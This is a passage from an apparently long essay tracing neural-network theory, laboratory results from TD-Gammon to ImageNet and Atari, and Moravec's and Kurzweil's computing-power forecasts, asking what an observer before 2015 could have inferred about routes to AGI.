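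The 2008 comment posted under Marvin Minsky's name, which nobody has confirmed he wrote, shows how people could overextend this result to networks of many layers. The commenter claimed that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of points in the image, but admitted to having no proof. The claim is false. A first group of layers can mark which neighbouring points belong together. The next can mark points joined by a path of two steps, the next by four, and so on, so an image with 1,024 points needs about ten such groups, each a few layers deep.

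The method takes a lot of computation because each group has to check about a billion combinations of start, midpoint and end. So the commenter was right that these networks are poorly suited to the task. But a reader who trusted the famous name could easily have mistaken a guess about deep networks for a theorem.

### Universal approximation

In 1989 several mathematicians, including George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik, proved results that seemed to point the other way. Take any continuous function f of inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε, however small. There is then a network with one hidden layer of N units for which, at every input x,

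|f(x) − Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε

Here σ is an S-shaped function, wᵢ and bᵢ determine how hidden unit i responds to the input, and vᵢ determines how much that unit contributes to the output.

The theorem proves only that good weights exist, though enthusiasts took it to mean that a neural network can learn anything. It does not limit N, which might be astronomically large, or show that training will find the weights or that a finite set of examples is enough to identify f. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, so this property alone is not a reason to expect networks to produce AGI.

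A deep network may need far fewer units than a network with one hidden layer to do the same task, as Yoshua Bengio and LeCun argued in 2007, partly from older results about electronic circuits. Some readers were therefore wrong to conclude that more than one hidden layer is a waste of effort.

A less famous theorem, proved by Andrew Barron in 1993, was better evidence for networks. It showed that for functions that are smooth in a particular sense, a network's squared error can fall in proportion to 1/N as the number of units N grows, whatever the number of inputs d. Methods that combine N features chosen in advance cannot guarantee better than about N^(−2/d). With 100 inputs, reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many units in a network, but may take 10⁵⁰ times as many fixed features. The network does better because it can adapt its features to the task. Like the more famous theorem,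 Barron's shows only that suitable weights exist, and its constants can be large, but it gave an observer in 2000 a reason to expect learned features to work better than hand-picked ones on complicated inputs.

### Local minima and overfitting

Gradient descent always moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a local minimum well above the lowest point. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether even a network of three units can fit a set of examples is NP-complete. Their result is about the hardest cases, not typical ones, but many people concluded that training large networks would usually fail. Cooper's result was just as discouraging for Bayesian networks.

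Bad local minima may be rarer in large networks. At a local minimum, the error has to curve upward in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, about one flat point in a million would be a minimum in a network with 20 weights, and practically none would be in a network with millions. The directions are not independent, so this argument is only suggestive. But in 2014, Yann Dauphin and colleagues presented theory and experiments indicating that the main obstacle was saddle points, where the error still falls in some direction.

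In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter identified another problem with deep networks, one that was easy to mistake for local minima. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the weights and by the slope of the activation function, which is at most ¼ for the usual S-shaped function. If the weights are around 1, ten layers shrink the signal at least a millionfold, so the early layers hardly learn. His diagnosis was correct but applied to a particular design. By 2011 researchers were using units whose slope is 1 whenever they are active.

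Learning theory raised another worry, overfitting. A model with many adjustable weights can memorise its training examples, accidents included, and then fail on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured a model's flexibility by d, the largest number of examples it can fit whatever their labels. Leaving out constants, they showed that with high probability

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √(d ln n / n)

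where n is the number of training examples. In 1989 Eric Baum and David Haussler used similar reasoning to suggest that a network with W weights needs about W/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. For 10% errors, that is ten examples per weight. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million weights and 1.2 million training photographs, or one photograph for every 50 weights.

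The inequality guarantees that enough data will prevent serious overfitting, even in the worst case. With less data, the model may still work, but the inequality no longer guarantees it. For the 2012 network, the right-hand side is far above 100%, so the inequality holds but is useless. Readers who took it as a law against large models mistook a sufficient amount of data for a necessary one.

Some theorists corrected this mistake in the 1990s. Peter Bartlett showed in 1996 that the size of a network's weights can matter more for generalisation than their number. Radford Neal argued from Bayesian principles in the same decade that scarce data is no reason to keep a network small. A careful reader in 2000 could have known that the usual warning against large networks was too strong, though no theory of the time predicted how well very large networks would work.

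Support vector machines, a rival method from the 1990s, looked much better in theory. Their training problem has no false minima, and some of their error bounds do not depend on the number of features. These properties made them a sensible choice for the small datasets of the time, but gave little reason to expect them to lead to AGI, because a method that is easy to analyse may not be the one that gains most from more data and faster computers.

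### The brain as an existence proof

The simplest theoretical argument for neural networks, which a commenter put to Yudkowsky in 2008, is that the brain is a network of neurons and is intelligent. This proves that a network can be intelligent, and it is a counterexample to any reading of *Perceptrons* as showing that no network of simple units could ever think.

The argument from the brain proves much less about artificial networks, as Yudkowsky's voodoo-doll objection implies. The brain may not learn by anything like backpropagation. The argument also supports whole brain emulation at least as well as it supports trained networks, since an emulation would keep details that an artificial network leaves out.

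An existence proof also doesn't show how long it will take to build something similar. Physicists worked out in the 1930s that nuclear fusion powers the Sun, so they knew it could release energy on a vast scale. But engineers can't use gravity to hold the fuel together, as the Sun does, so they have to use magnets or lasers, and no fusion power station sells electricity yet.

Papert also thought that experiments on small groups of simulated neurons could teach researchers nothing about walking or thinking, just as a biologist cannot learn how a tiger looks from knowing how life began. He saw no reason to expect a single mechanism behind all thought just because it all takes place in one brain, and he did not expect either networks or rule-based programs to win outright. The transformer's success with text, images and sound suggests that he underestimated how much one mechanism could do, though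 he was right that the brain alone could not settle the matter.

An observer in 2001 who was certain that some kind of artificial network could be intelligent still had to estimate how likely engineers were to find suitable units, a good learning rule and the right starting structure before another route succeeded. If each discovery had an even chance given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be one in eight. The observer needed to look at what actual networks had learned to do to improve on such guesses.

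## Laboratory results available before 2015

In the 1990s, one neural network learned to play backgammon almost as well as the best people, and another read the amounts on bank cheques. Over the next fifteen years, a chess computer, a driverless car and a quiz program achieved results at least as striking with little or no use of neural networks. The approach that looked strongest therefore depended a good deal on the year.

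### To 2005: small networks, strong rivals

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a network that learned backgammon at IBM by playing both sides of the board. Its weights started at random, so its first games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. It estimated the likely result of every legal move, played the one that looked best, and then corrected itself by the rule

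Δw = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the network's estimate of the result after move t, and the sum covers all moves k up to t. ∇Yₖ measures how the estimate at move k responds to each weight, α is the step size, and λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back a correction reaches. If the network gave White a 60% chance of winning and only 50% one move later, it lowered its estimate for the earlier position. After the last move, the actual result replaced Yₜ₊₁, so nobody had to label the good moves.

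A network with 40 hidden units, given only the number of pieces on each point, reached a strong intermediate level at backgammon after 200,000 games. This matched Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. He then added features he had designed by hand for the older program, which made the network much stronger. In 1991 TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. A later version lost one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie, and experts changed some of their standard opening moves because of the program.

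Tesauro reported that TD-Gammon showed "good scaling behavior": its play improved substantially as he enlarged the network and trained it longer. He also explained why backgammon might suit the method unusually well. The dice force a learner to explore new positions, small changes on the board make small changes in the odds, and even a simple linear formula plays better than a typical beginner. He expected chess and Go to be harder. No comparable result in either game followed for years, so an observer in 2000 could fairly have treated TD-Gammon as an isolated success.

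IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions a second on 480 custom chips, and evaluated them using some 8,000 features that its engineers had largely designed and tuned by hand. Deep Blue needed most of its computing for search during the game, whereas TD-Gammon needed most of its computing for training beforehand. The backgammon expert Kit Woolsey told Tesauro that chess computers were strongest where calculation decided the game, while TD-Gammon was strongest in vague positions that called for judgement. Judgement seems the more useful ability for a general AI, but Deep Blue won at the game AI researchers had cared about most for decades, and did so with very little learning.

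Handwriting recognition allowed a more direct comparison of methods. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) tested many methods on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their own network, LeNet-5, was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small feature detectors across the whole image, so a detector for a stroke in one corner also worked in the others. Because connections shared weights, the network had only 60,000 adjustable weights for about 345,000 connections.

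| Method | Errors on test digits |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Comparison with the most similar training digits | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 4.5% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| Best support vector machine, also using altered digits | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies added to the training set | 0.8% |
| Three smaller LeNets combined | 0.7% |

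LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in these figures at about 0.1 points, so the top three were practically tied. They found the support vector machine remarkable because it had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done just as well if someone had scrambled every image's pixels in the same way. The ordinary network did far worse. An observer might reasonably have concluded that LeNet owed its success more to clever human design than to the general power of neural networks.

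The stronger evidence for networks was that their error fell as they got larger and had more training data. LeNet-1, from 1989, had about 2,600 weights and an error rate of 1.7%. LeNet-4 had 17,000 weights and an error rate of 1.1%, and LeNet-5's was lower still. LeNet-5's error also fell each time the researchers doubled its training set, from 15,000 digits to 30,000 and then to 60,000. They expected the advantage of networks to become "more striking" as databases grew, partly because the best support vector machine needed roughly 70 times as much computation per digit. They also noted that local minima, which had worried theorists, did not seem to be a major problem in practice, and called this a theoretical mystery.

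They even had a rough formula for the benefit of more data:

error on new examples − error on training examples ≈ k(h/P)^α

P is the number of training examples, h measures the machine's capacity, k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, four times as much data halves the gap. But the formula, like the theorists' bound on overfitting, does not show how low the error itself can go.

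The same paper describes a cheque reader trained end to end. Such systems usually had modules for finding the amount, splitting it into digits, recognising each digit and checking the result, and engineers tuned each module separately. LeCun and colleagues instead adjusted the modules together to reduce errors on the whole amount. Banks used the system to read millions of cheques. End-to-end training, one part of the third level of specificity, was therefore in commercial use by 1998, but with tens of thousands of weights instead of billions.

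For text, the best evidence about scale came from a project to improve a grammar checker. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained four simple learners, one of them a perceptron, to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right word, so no one had to label examples by hand. They used up to a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. Average accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the text grew tenfold, and no learner's accuracy was close to levelling off at the million words researchers normally used.

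Banko and Brill measured how often one of two learners was right when the other was wrong. This share fell from 26% with a million words of training data to 16% with a billion, so the learners increasingly made the same mistakes. Letting three learners vote stopped helping much after a million words and eventually made results worse. These findings do not prove that the choice of algorithm hardly matters once there is enough data, but Banko and Brill did advise their field to spend more effort on collecting data and less on comparing methods trained on small samples.

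They also tried training without correct answers, using labels that a committee of classifiers gave to new text. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. A billion words with the correct answers gave 98.8%. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word, a task for which the text itself supplies the correct answers. On one small collection of text, the network's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from, was 24% lower than that of the best word-counting model. A run on 14 million words took three weeks on 40 processors.

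The most public success of these years came from probabilistic methods. In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanley, from Stanford University, was the fastest at just under seven hours. Its software treated every sensor reading as uncertain evidence. When a bump tilts the car, two laser readings taken moments apart can make flat ground look like a ledge, so the software estimated how much Stanley's position error might have grown between readings before classifying anything as an obstacle. It also learned during the drive, using lasers to identify safe ground nearby and a statistical model of that ground's colour to find safe road farther ahead.

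By the end of 2005, the evidence favoured the first level, AI that mostly learns, at least for seeing, reading and handling language. Deep Blue was the main counterexample. The evidence for the second level, a neural network, was one outstanding result in backgammon and a near tie with other methods at recognising handwritten digits. The support for very large networks was limited to a few trends of performance improving with size, over a small range of sizes, and nobody had a reliable way to train networks with many layers. Text prediction was a specialised tool for translation and speech recognition, and no experiment had shown it leading to broader abilities.

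### Deep networks return, 2006 to 2008

In 2006 Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, offered a way round the fading error signals that had made deep networks so hard to train. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, and adjusted the whole network afterwards. Each layer learned to model the activity of the layer beneath it. The rule for the weight between a lower unit x and an upper unit h is

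Δw = η(⟨xh⟩data − ⟨xh⟩sample)

where ⟨xh⟩ is the average of the product of the two activities. The first average comes from real examples and the second from examples that the network generates itself. The weight therefore grows if the two units are active together more often in reality than in the network's own inventions. The first term is the Hebbian learning on which Bostrom had pinned his hopes in 1998.

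The deep belief network made 1.25% errors on MNIST without any built-in knowledge of images. This was a small improvement over a support vector machine, at 1.4%, and an ordinary network, at about 1.5%. The difference was bigger on harder images. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors* (2007), Hugo Larochelle and colleagues tested several methods on digits with rotations and cluttered backgrounds. On plain digits, the deep belief network and the best support vector machine both made about 3% errors. When random noise filled the background, the deep network made 6.7% and the support vector machine 14.6%. The deep network still got nearly half wrong on rotated digits in front of photographs. Larochelle and colleagues called these image sets "toy datasets", but also possible "milestones on the road to AI".

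A fair reader in 2008 could nevertheless have seen probabilistic methods as the most advanced in the field. DARPA had followed the desert race with its Urban Challenge in November 2007, in which six driverless cars completed a course with traffic and junctions. Commercial speech recognisers relied on hidden Markov models, which assign probabilities to sequences of sounds. Google's translation programs chose among possible sentences using statistics from enormous collections of text. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google trained word-counting models on up to two trillion words and found that translation quality kept improving up to the largest model, although more slowly towards the end. No neural network for predicting text could be trained on nearly that much data at the time.

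Even the revival of neural networks looked like a branch of probability theory. Hinton (2005) described the human visual system as a "graphical model" (a network of probabilities) with billions of variables. His own model of digits had 1.7 million connections. At the main neural network conference, Hinton (2007) gave a tutorial, *Deep Belief Nets*, on building such networks as probabilistic models of unlabelled data and combining them with other statistical methods. Someone who followed this work could well have expected neural networks to end up as one of many kinds of probabilistic model. It was therefore quite reasonable for Yudkowsky to often mention Bayesian networks alongside neural ones in his 2008 posts.

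But these successes were much weaker evidence that general AI would come from building a Bayesian agent. Stanley's builders had decided in advance which quantities it should estimate, and its software could not do unrelated tasks such as translation. No agent that found its own hypotheses about everything had achieved comparable success.

An early hint of the fourth level came in 2008, when Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a neural network to tell real Wikipedia passages from passages in which they had replaced the middle word. What it learned helped it with other tasks, such as working out who did what to whom in a sentence. But a reader had to follow a specialist conference to know of the work, and the tasks were all small exercises in grammar and word meaning.

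### Graphics chips and contests, 2009 to 2011

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, argued that deep belief networks were too small. The four published examples whose size they could establish had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and they wanted 100 million. They cited Banko and Brill's finding about text to suggest that scale might bring large gains. A graphics chip, made for video games, ran the training up to 72 times as fast as an ordinary processor. For one model with 45 million weights, going through a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. The paper compared training speeds but did not test whether larger networks were better at recognising things, so the case for scale was still an argument by analogy.

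A year later, a group in Switzerland supplied some of the missing evidence. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) wondered why researchers kept inventing more complicated methods when nobody had tried a very large plain network. They trained such networks with ordinary backpropagation, without convolution or layer-by-layer pretraining, and slightly deformed the training digits before every pass so that a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

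| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Hours of training | Errors on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best previous result was 0.39%, so the new record meant only four fewer errors in 10,000 digits, which could easily be luck. The method was more important than the record. An algorithm from the 1980s had caught up with every later refinement, mainly because a graphics card made it about 40 times faster. Without the card, the largest network would have taken about six months to train. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", which was a bold conclusion to draw from one set of digits.

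Wider tests soon supported these earlier results. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports an error rate of 0.31%, reached by combining several networks. In the same year the group won contests in recognising Chinese handwriting and German traffic signs, this time with convolutional networks. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports an error rate of 0.54% on the traffic signs, half that of human volunteers. The error rate on a set of 3,755 Chinese characters was 6.5%, compared with 10% for the best earlier method. On small colour photographs of ten kinds of object it was 11.2%, compared with 18.5%. All these images were at most 48 pixels on a side, and most had a single centred object, so a sceptic could still doubt that the method would work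 on ordinary photographs.

Speech recognition was the other field where neural networks outperformed older methods. In 2009 researchers in Toronto used deep belief networks to recognise individual speech sounds, and in 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft applied a network with seven hidden layers to telephone conversations. It reduced the proportion of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%, an exceptionally large improvement for the field. However, the network replaced only one component of the recogniser, and a hidden Markov model still combined the sounds into words.

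Rival approaches also advanced. From 2006, Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method that Veness and colleagues used in their approximation to AIXI, greatly improved computer Go. In August 2008 MoGo, a program that used this method and ran on 800 processor cores, beat the professional Kim Myungwan with a nine-stone advantage. By 2013 a similar program needed only a four-stone advantage to beat a professional. Progress in Go thus seemed to depend on search and computing power, without requiring a deep network.

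In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson drew on about 200 million pages of text and used more than 100 techniques to analyse questions, find candidate answers and score the evidence for them. It learned from past questions how much weight to give each score. Winning a general quiz looks much more like broad intelligence than reading traffic signs does, and Watson did it with the kind of hybrid system that Minsky and Goertzel had recommended. Its win was perhaps the best single piece of evidence at the time against expecting one large network to do everything.

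In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, to predict the next character of Wikipedia. Training took five days on eight graphics chips. The network learned real words, some grammar and how to close brackets it had opened, but its sentences made no sense. It also predicted the text slightly worse than a good hand-designed compression program. Someone comparing the network with Watson that year would probably not have guessed that the network's approach would prove more successful.

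By the end of 2011, the second level had good support in vision and speech, but not in reasoning, planning or answering questions. The third level had become a serious possibility, because larger networks kept improving whenever researchers had enough computing power to train them. But no network had yet beaten the standard methods on a large collection of ordinary photographs.

### From photographs to sentences, 2012 to 2014

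In June 2012, a group at Google described a much bigger experiment in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012). They trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled images from the internet, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. One of its units learned to respond to human faces, although no labels identified the faces in the images. After further training with labels, the network assigned 15.8% of photographs to the correct category out of 22,000, compared with less than 10% for the previous best method. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post written that week, credited the advance to "just … throwing more computation at the problem".

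The decisive result came a few months later in the ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with a convolutional network that had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network had eight layers of weights and trained for about six days on two graphics cards. It had a thousand times as many weights as LeNet-5, but the design was recognisably similar. The three researchers wrote that faster chips and larger datasets should be enough to improve it further.

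Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2013), in *Representation learning*, called this "the latest breakthrough", and other groups quickly adopted the method. The winning error rate fell to about 11% in 2013 and to 6.7% in 2014. One researcher who trained himself on the task had an error rate of about 5%. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make such networks misclassify a picture. The networks had learned categories that usually agreed with ours but could differ from them in strange ways, much as Yudkowsky had feared in "Magical Categories".

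That month DeepMind published its Atari player, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues had trained on seven games. Its only inputs were the screen and the score, and it used the same network design and settings for every game. Like TD-Gammon, it adjusted each estimate of future reward toward the next one. It also stored past moves and kept learning from random samples of them, so its learning did not depend only on its most recent play. It beat earlier learning methods on six games and an expert human player on three.

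| Game | Network's average score | Human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The network did well in games where quick reactions were enough and badly in those that required planning further ahead. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues showed that Monte Carlo tree search scored higher than the network on all seven games. The comparison was uneven because the search program could try out moves in a copy of the game, which no one can do with the real world. But the result gave an observer a reason to expect that general AI would need planning as well as a trained network.

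Neural networks were also playing Go well by the end of 2014. That December, Chris Maddison and colleagues trained a network to imitate expert players, and it predicted the expert's move 55% of the time. Without any search, it beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97% of games and played about as well as a tree-search program that simulated a million positions per move.

The evidence from language was harder to interpret. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, a small network that learns to predict words from their neighbours and so gives each word a position in a space of several hundred dimensions. Directions in this space often have a meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The team tested the method on thousands of such puzzles, varying the amount of training text and the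 number of dimensions. Using 32 times as much text raised accuracy from 13% to 23% with 50 dimensions, and from 24% to 50% with 600. More text helped most when the model was also larger, which is similar to the lesson that later drove the growth of language models.

In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used recurrent networks to translate whole sentences. One network read an English sentence and compressed it into a list of numbers, and another produced the French translation from that list, one word at a time. A group of five such pairs scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. A standard statistical system scored 33.3 and the best system of the time 37.0. The networks learned to translate entirely from 12 million pairs of sentences, without a built-in grammar or dictionary. They were trained end to end on a task that seems to require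 some understanding, and they almost matched the product of decades of specialised work.

At the end of 2014, an observer had strong evidence from vision and speech, and promising evidence from translation, for the third level (large networks trained as one piece). For the fourth level, the observer had only separate clues: word vectors, character predictors that produced fluent nonsense, and a translator that produced sentences by predicting one word after another.

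### What nobody had shown by the end of 2014

Several results that now make the success of language models look natural came later:

| Result | First clear demonstration |
|---|---|
| Error falls along a regular curve as data grows, across several kinds of task | 2017 |
| A network trained to predict text can learn many other language tasks with little extra training | 2018 |
| A text predictor attempts new tasks without any further training | 2019 |
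| The benefit of more weights, data and computing follows a formula over many orders of magnitude | 2020 |

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that when data and computing are plentiful, a language model's prediction error L falls with its number of weights N roughly as L ∝ N^(−0.076). Doubling the number of weights reduces the error by about 5%, and the curve stayed smooth from small models to very large ones. A laboratory could use the formula to estimate the error of a model a hundred times larger before paying to train it.

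Laboratory results from before 2015 justified trying larger models, but researchers could not tell from them how far the improvement would go, or whether lower prediction error would turn into better reasoning. A curve fitted to the first four networks of Cireşan and colleagues implies that doubling the weights cuts errors by about 10%. But the fit rests on a difference of 14 misclassified digits, and their fifth network did worse than the third despite having more weights. Banko and Brill's straight lines held over a thousandfold increase in data, but only for simple learners on one narrow task.

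The lack of a general text model mattered even more for the fourth level. Every language system before 2015 did only the job it was trained for, and a new job required new training data or new components. The 2014 translation network was trained on about 300 million words of English, but it could not answer questions about that text.

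## Forecasts from computing power

The group that set a digit-reading record in 2010 with a 1980s algorithm gave most of the credit to a faster chip. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1970s that computing power sets the pace of AI, and he used the idea to forecast when machines would match people. His method has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer needs to do the work of a human brain.
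2. Find out how many operations a second a fixed sum of money buys today, and how quickly that number doubles.
3. Work out the year in which the money will buy enough.

In symbols, T = t₀ + d log₂(B/C). B is the brain's computing rate, C is the rate that the money buys in year t₀, and d is the doubling time in years.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. Nobody knows how to count the operations in a thought, but by the 1990s engineers had written programs that do roughly what the retina does. The retina is connected to the brain by about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000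 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one chess position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took his close match with Deep Blue as support. This support is weak, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

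The step from retina to brain is also doubtful. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. That makes the brain only about 2,700 times as large as the retina and lowers the estimate to 2.7 million MIPS. Anders Sandberg pointed out when the paper came out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, though this comparison implies it is too large. Sandberg also made an estimate from the signals that pass between groups of neurons in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution can as easily make one big neuron as two small ones. He also said that counting signals measures the brain's "fuss" rather than its useful computation.

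The last machine in Moravec's data on the price of computing is a 1997 personal computer that cost $2,950 and ran at 350 MIPS, or 119 MIPS per $1,000. He estimated that computing per dollar had doubled every 24 months until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. His estimate of the brain's computing power is 840,000 times 119 MIPS, so $1,000 would buy that much after 19.7 doublings. The table gives the year in which this would happen under his brain estimate and three others.

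| Estimate for the brain (MIPS) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million (retina's size corrected) | 2011 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 10 million (Moravec's estimate of 1988) | 2013 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 100 million (Moravec's estimate of 1998) | 2017 | 2027 | 2036 |
| 10 billion (Sandberg's count of signals) | 2023 | 2036 | 2050 |

Moravec predicted the 2020s, later than his fastest trend implies. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only three to seven years, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. The choice of doubling time can move the date by two decades.

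Moravec's hardware forecast turned out roughly right for graphics chips. Ordinary processors began to speed up more slowly in the mid-2000s, but in 2020 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card that could do about 30 trillion standard arithmetic operations a second, and more than 100 trillion at a lower precision that is good enough for neural networks. However, Moravec had been measuring general-purpose computing, and such a card can't replace an ordinary processor for most programs.

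### Moving dates

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how Moravec's forecasts changed. In 1974 he counted switching events in the brain, arrived at a trillion operations a second, and thought an Apollo-scale effort could reach that in ten years by wiring together a million microprocessors. By the end of the decade he had given up on an Apollo programme for AI and expected a supercomputer to be powerful enough in about 20 years. In *Mind Children* (1988) he based his estimate on the retina for the first time, scaling up to the whole brain by number of neurons, and got 10 trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS.

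Moravec's 1988 book predicted humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998). His next book also predicted it in forty years, but in $1,000 computers. Between 1978 and 1998, his date for humanlike machines moved from about 1988 to about 2038. Some of that delay came from a change in what he was forecasting, since he had stopped expecting anyone to spend billions on one artificial person and was waiting for the price to fall.

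The 1998 dates also show that he expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. He thought cheap computers would match the brain before 2030, but he planned four generations of robots, a decade apiece, comparable in turn to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He wasn't consistent about this, though. In a reply to a reader that April, he wrote of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

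The best-known later version is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations a second, or about 10¹⁶ per person, a hundred times Moravec's figure. According to the German trade paper Computerwoche, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ computations a second in 2020, computers to simulate a whole brain in 2025, and the "singularity" to follow in 2045. By then, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations a second, up from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s. Computing per dollar would have to double about every five months for more than a decade, far faster than it ever had.

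Kurzweil also thought the software would come from models of the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he claimed that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year, and that the models would follow closely. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation indistinguishable from a person's, before the end of the 2020s.

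### What computing power implies about the route

A predicted date doesn't by itself show which route will lead to advanced AI. Kurzweil combined his hardware graph with the idea of reverse-engineering the brain, and Moravec combined his with the idea of robots that developers would improve step by step, much as evolution improved animals. Yudkowsky, who wanted people to program a seed AI by hand, predicted in 1999 that it would take off in 2020. Shane Legg later made his own hardware graph, with learning algorithms in mind.

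The computing power needed depends on the route to AI. Moravec's figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as brain tissue, whereas the emulation roadmap's favoured levels of detail need 10¹⁸ operations a second or more. Someone who planned to evolve a mind from scratch would need enough computing power for the whole search. One estimate from about 2006 put all the computing that animal brains had done before modern humans appeared at around 10⁴³ operations. For a system that learns, the computation used in training matters as well as the computation used to run it. A brain working at Moravec's rate for thirty years does about 10²³ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 fell far short of an adult human's abilities, so this match does not confirm his estimate, but a forecaster could have calculated the thirty-year total in 1998.

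Moravec's observations about robots were more useful for choosing a paradigm. With 1 MIPS, a vision program could follow a white line. With 10 it could track a complicated grey patch, as smart bombs did, and with 100 it could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a coarse sense of the space around it. Careful hand-coding worked best at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS the programs weighed so many possibilities that learning set their parameters better than "overburdened programmers" could. Text-reading programs of the late 1980s used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and a decade later the best ones learned everything from examples. Moravec expected learning of all sorts to matter more as computers improved. That forecast is at the first level of specificity, and his observations gave a reason for it.

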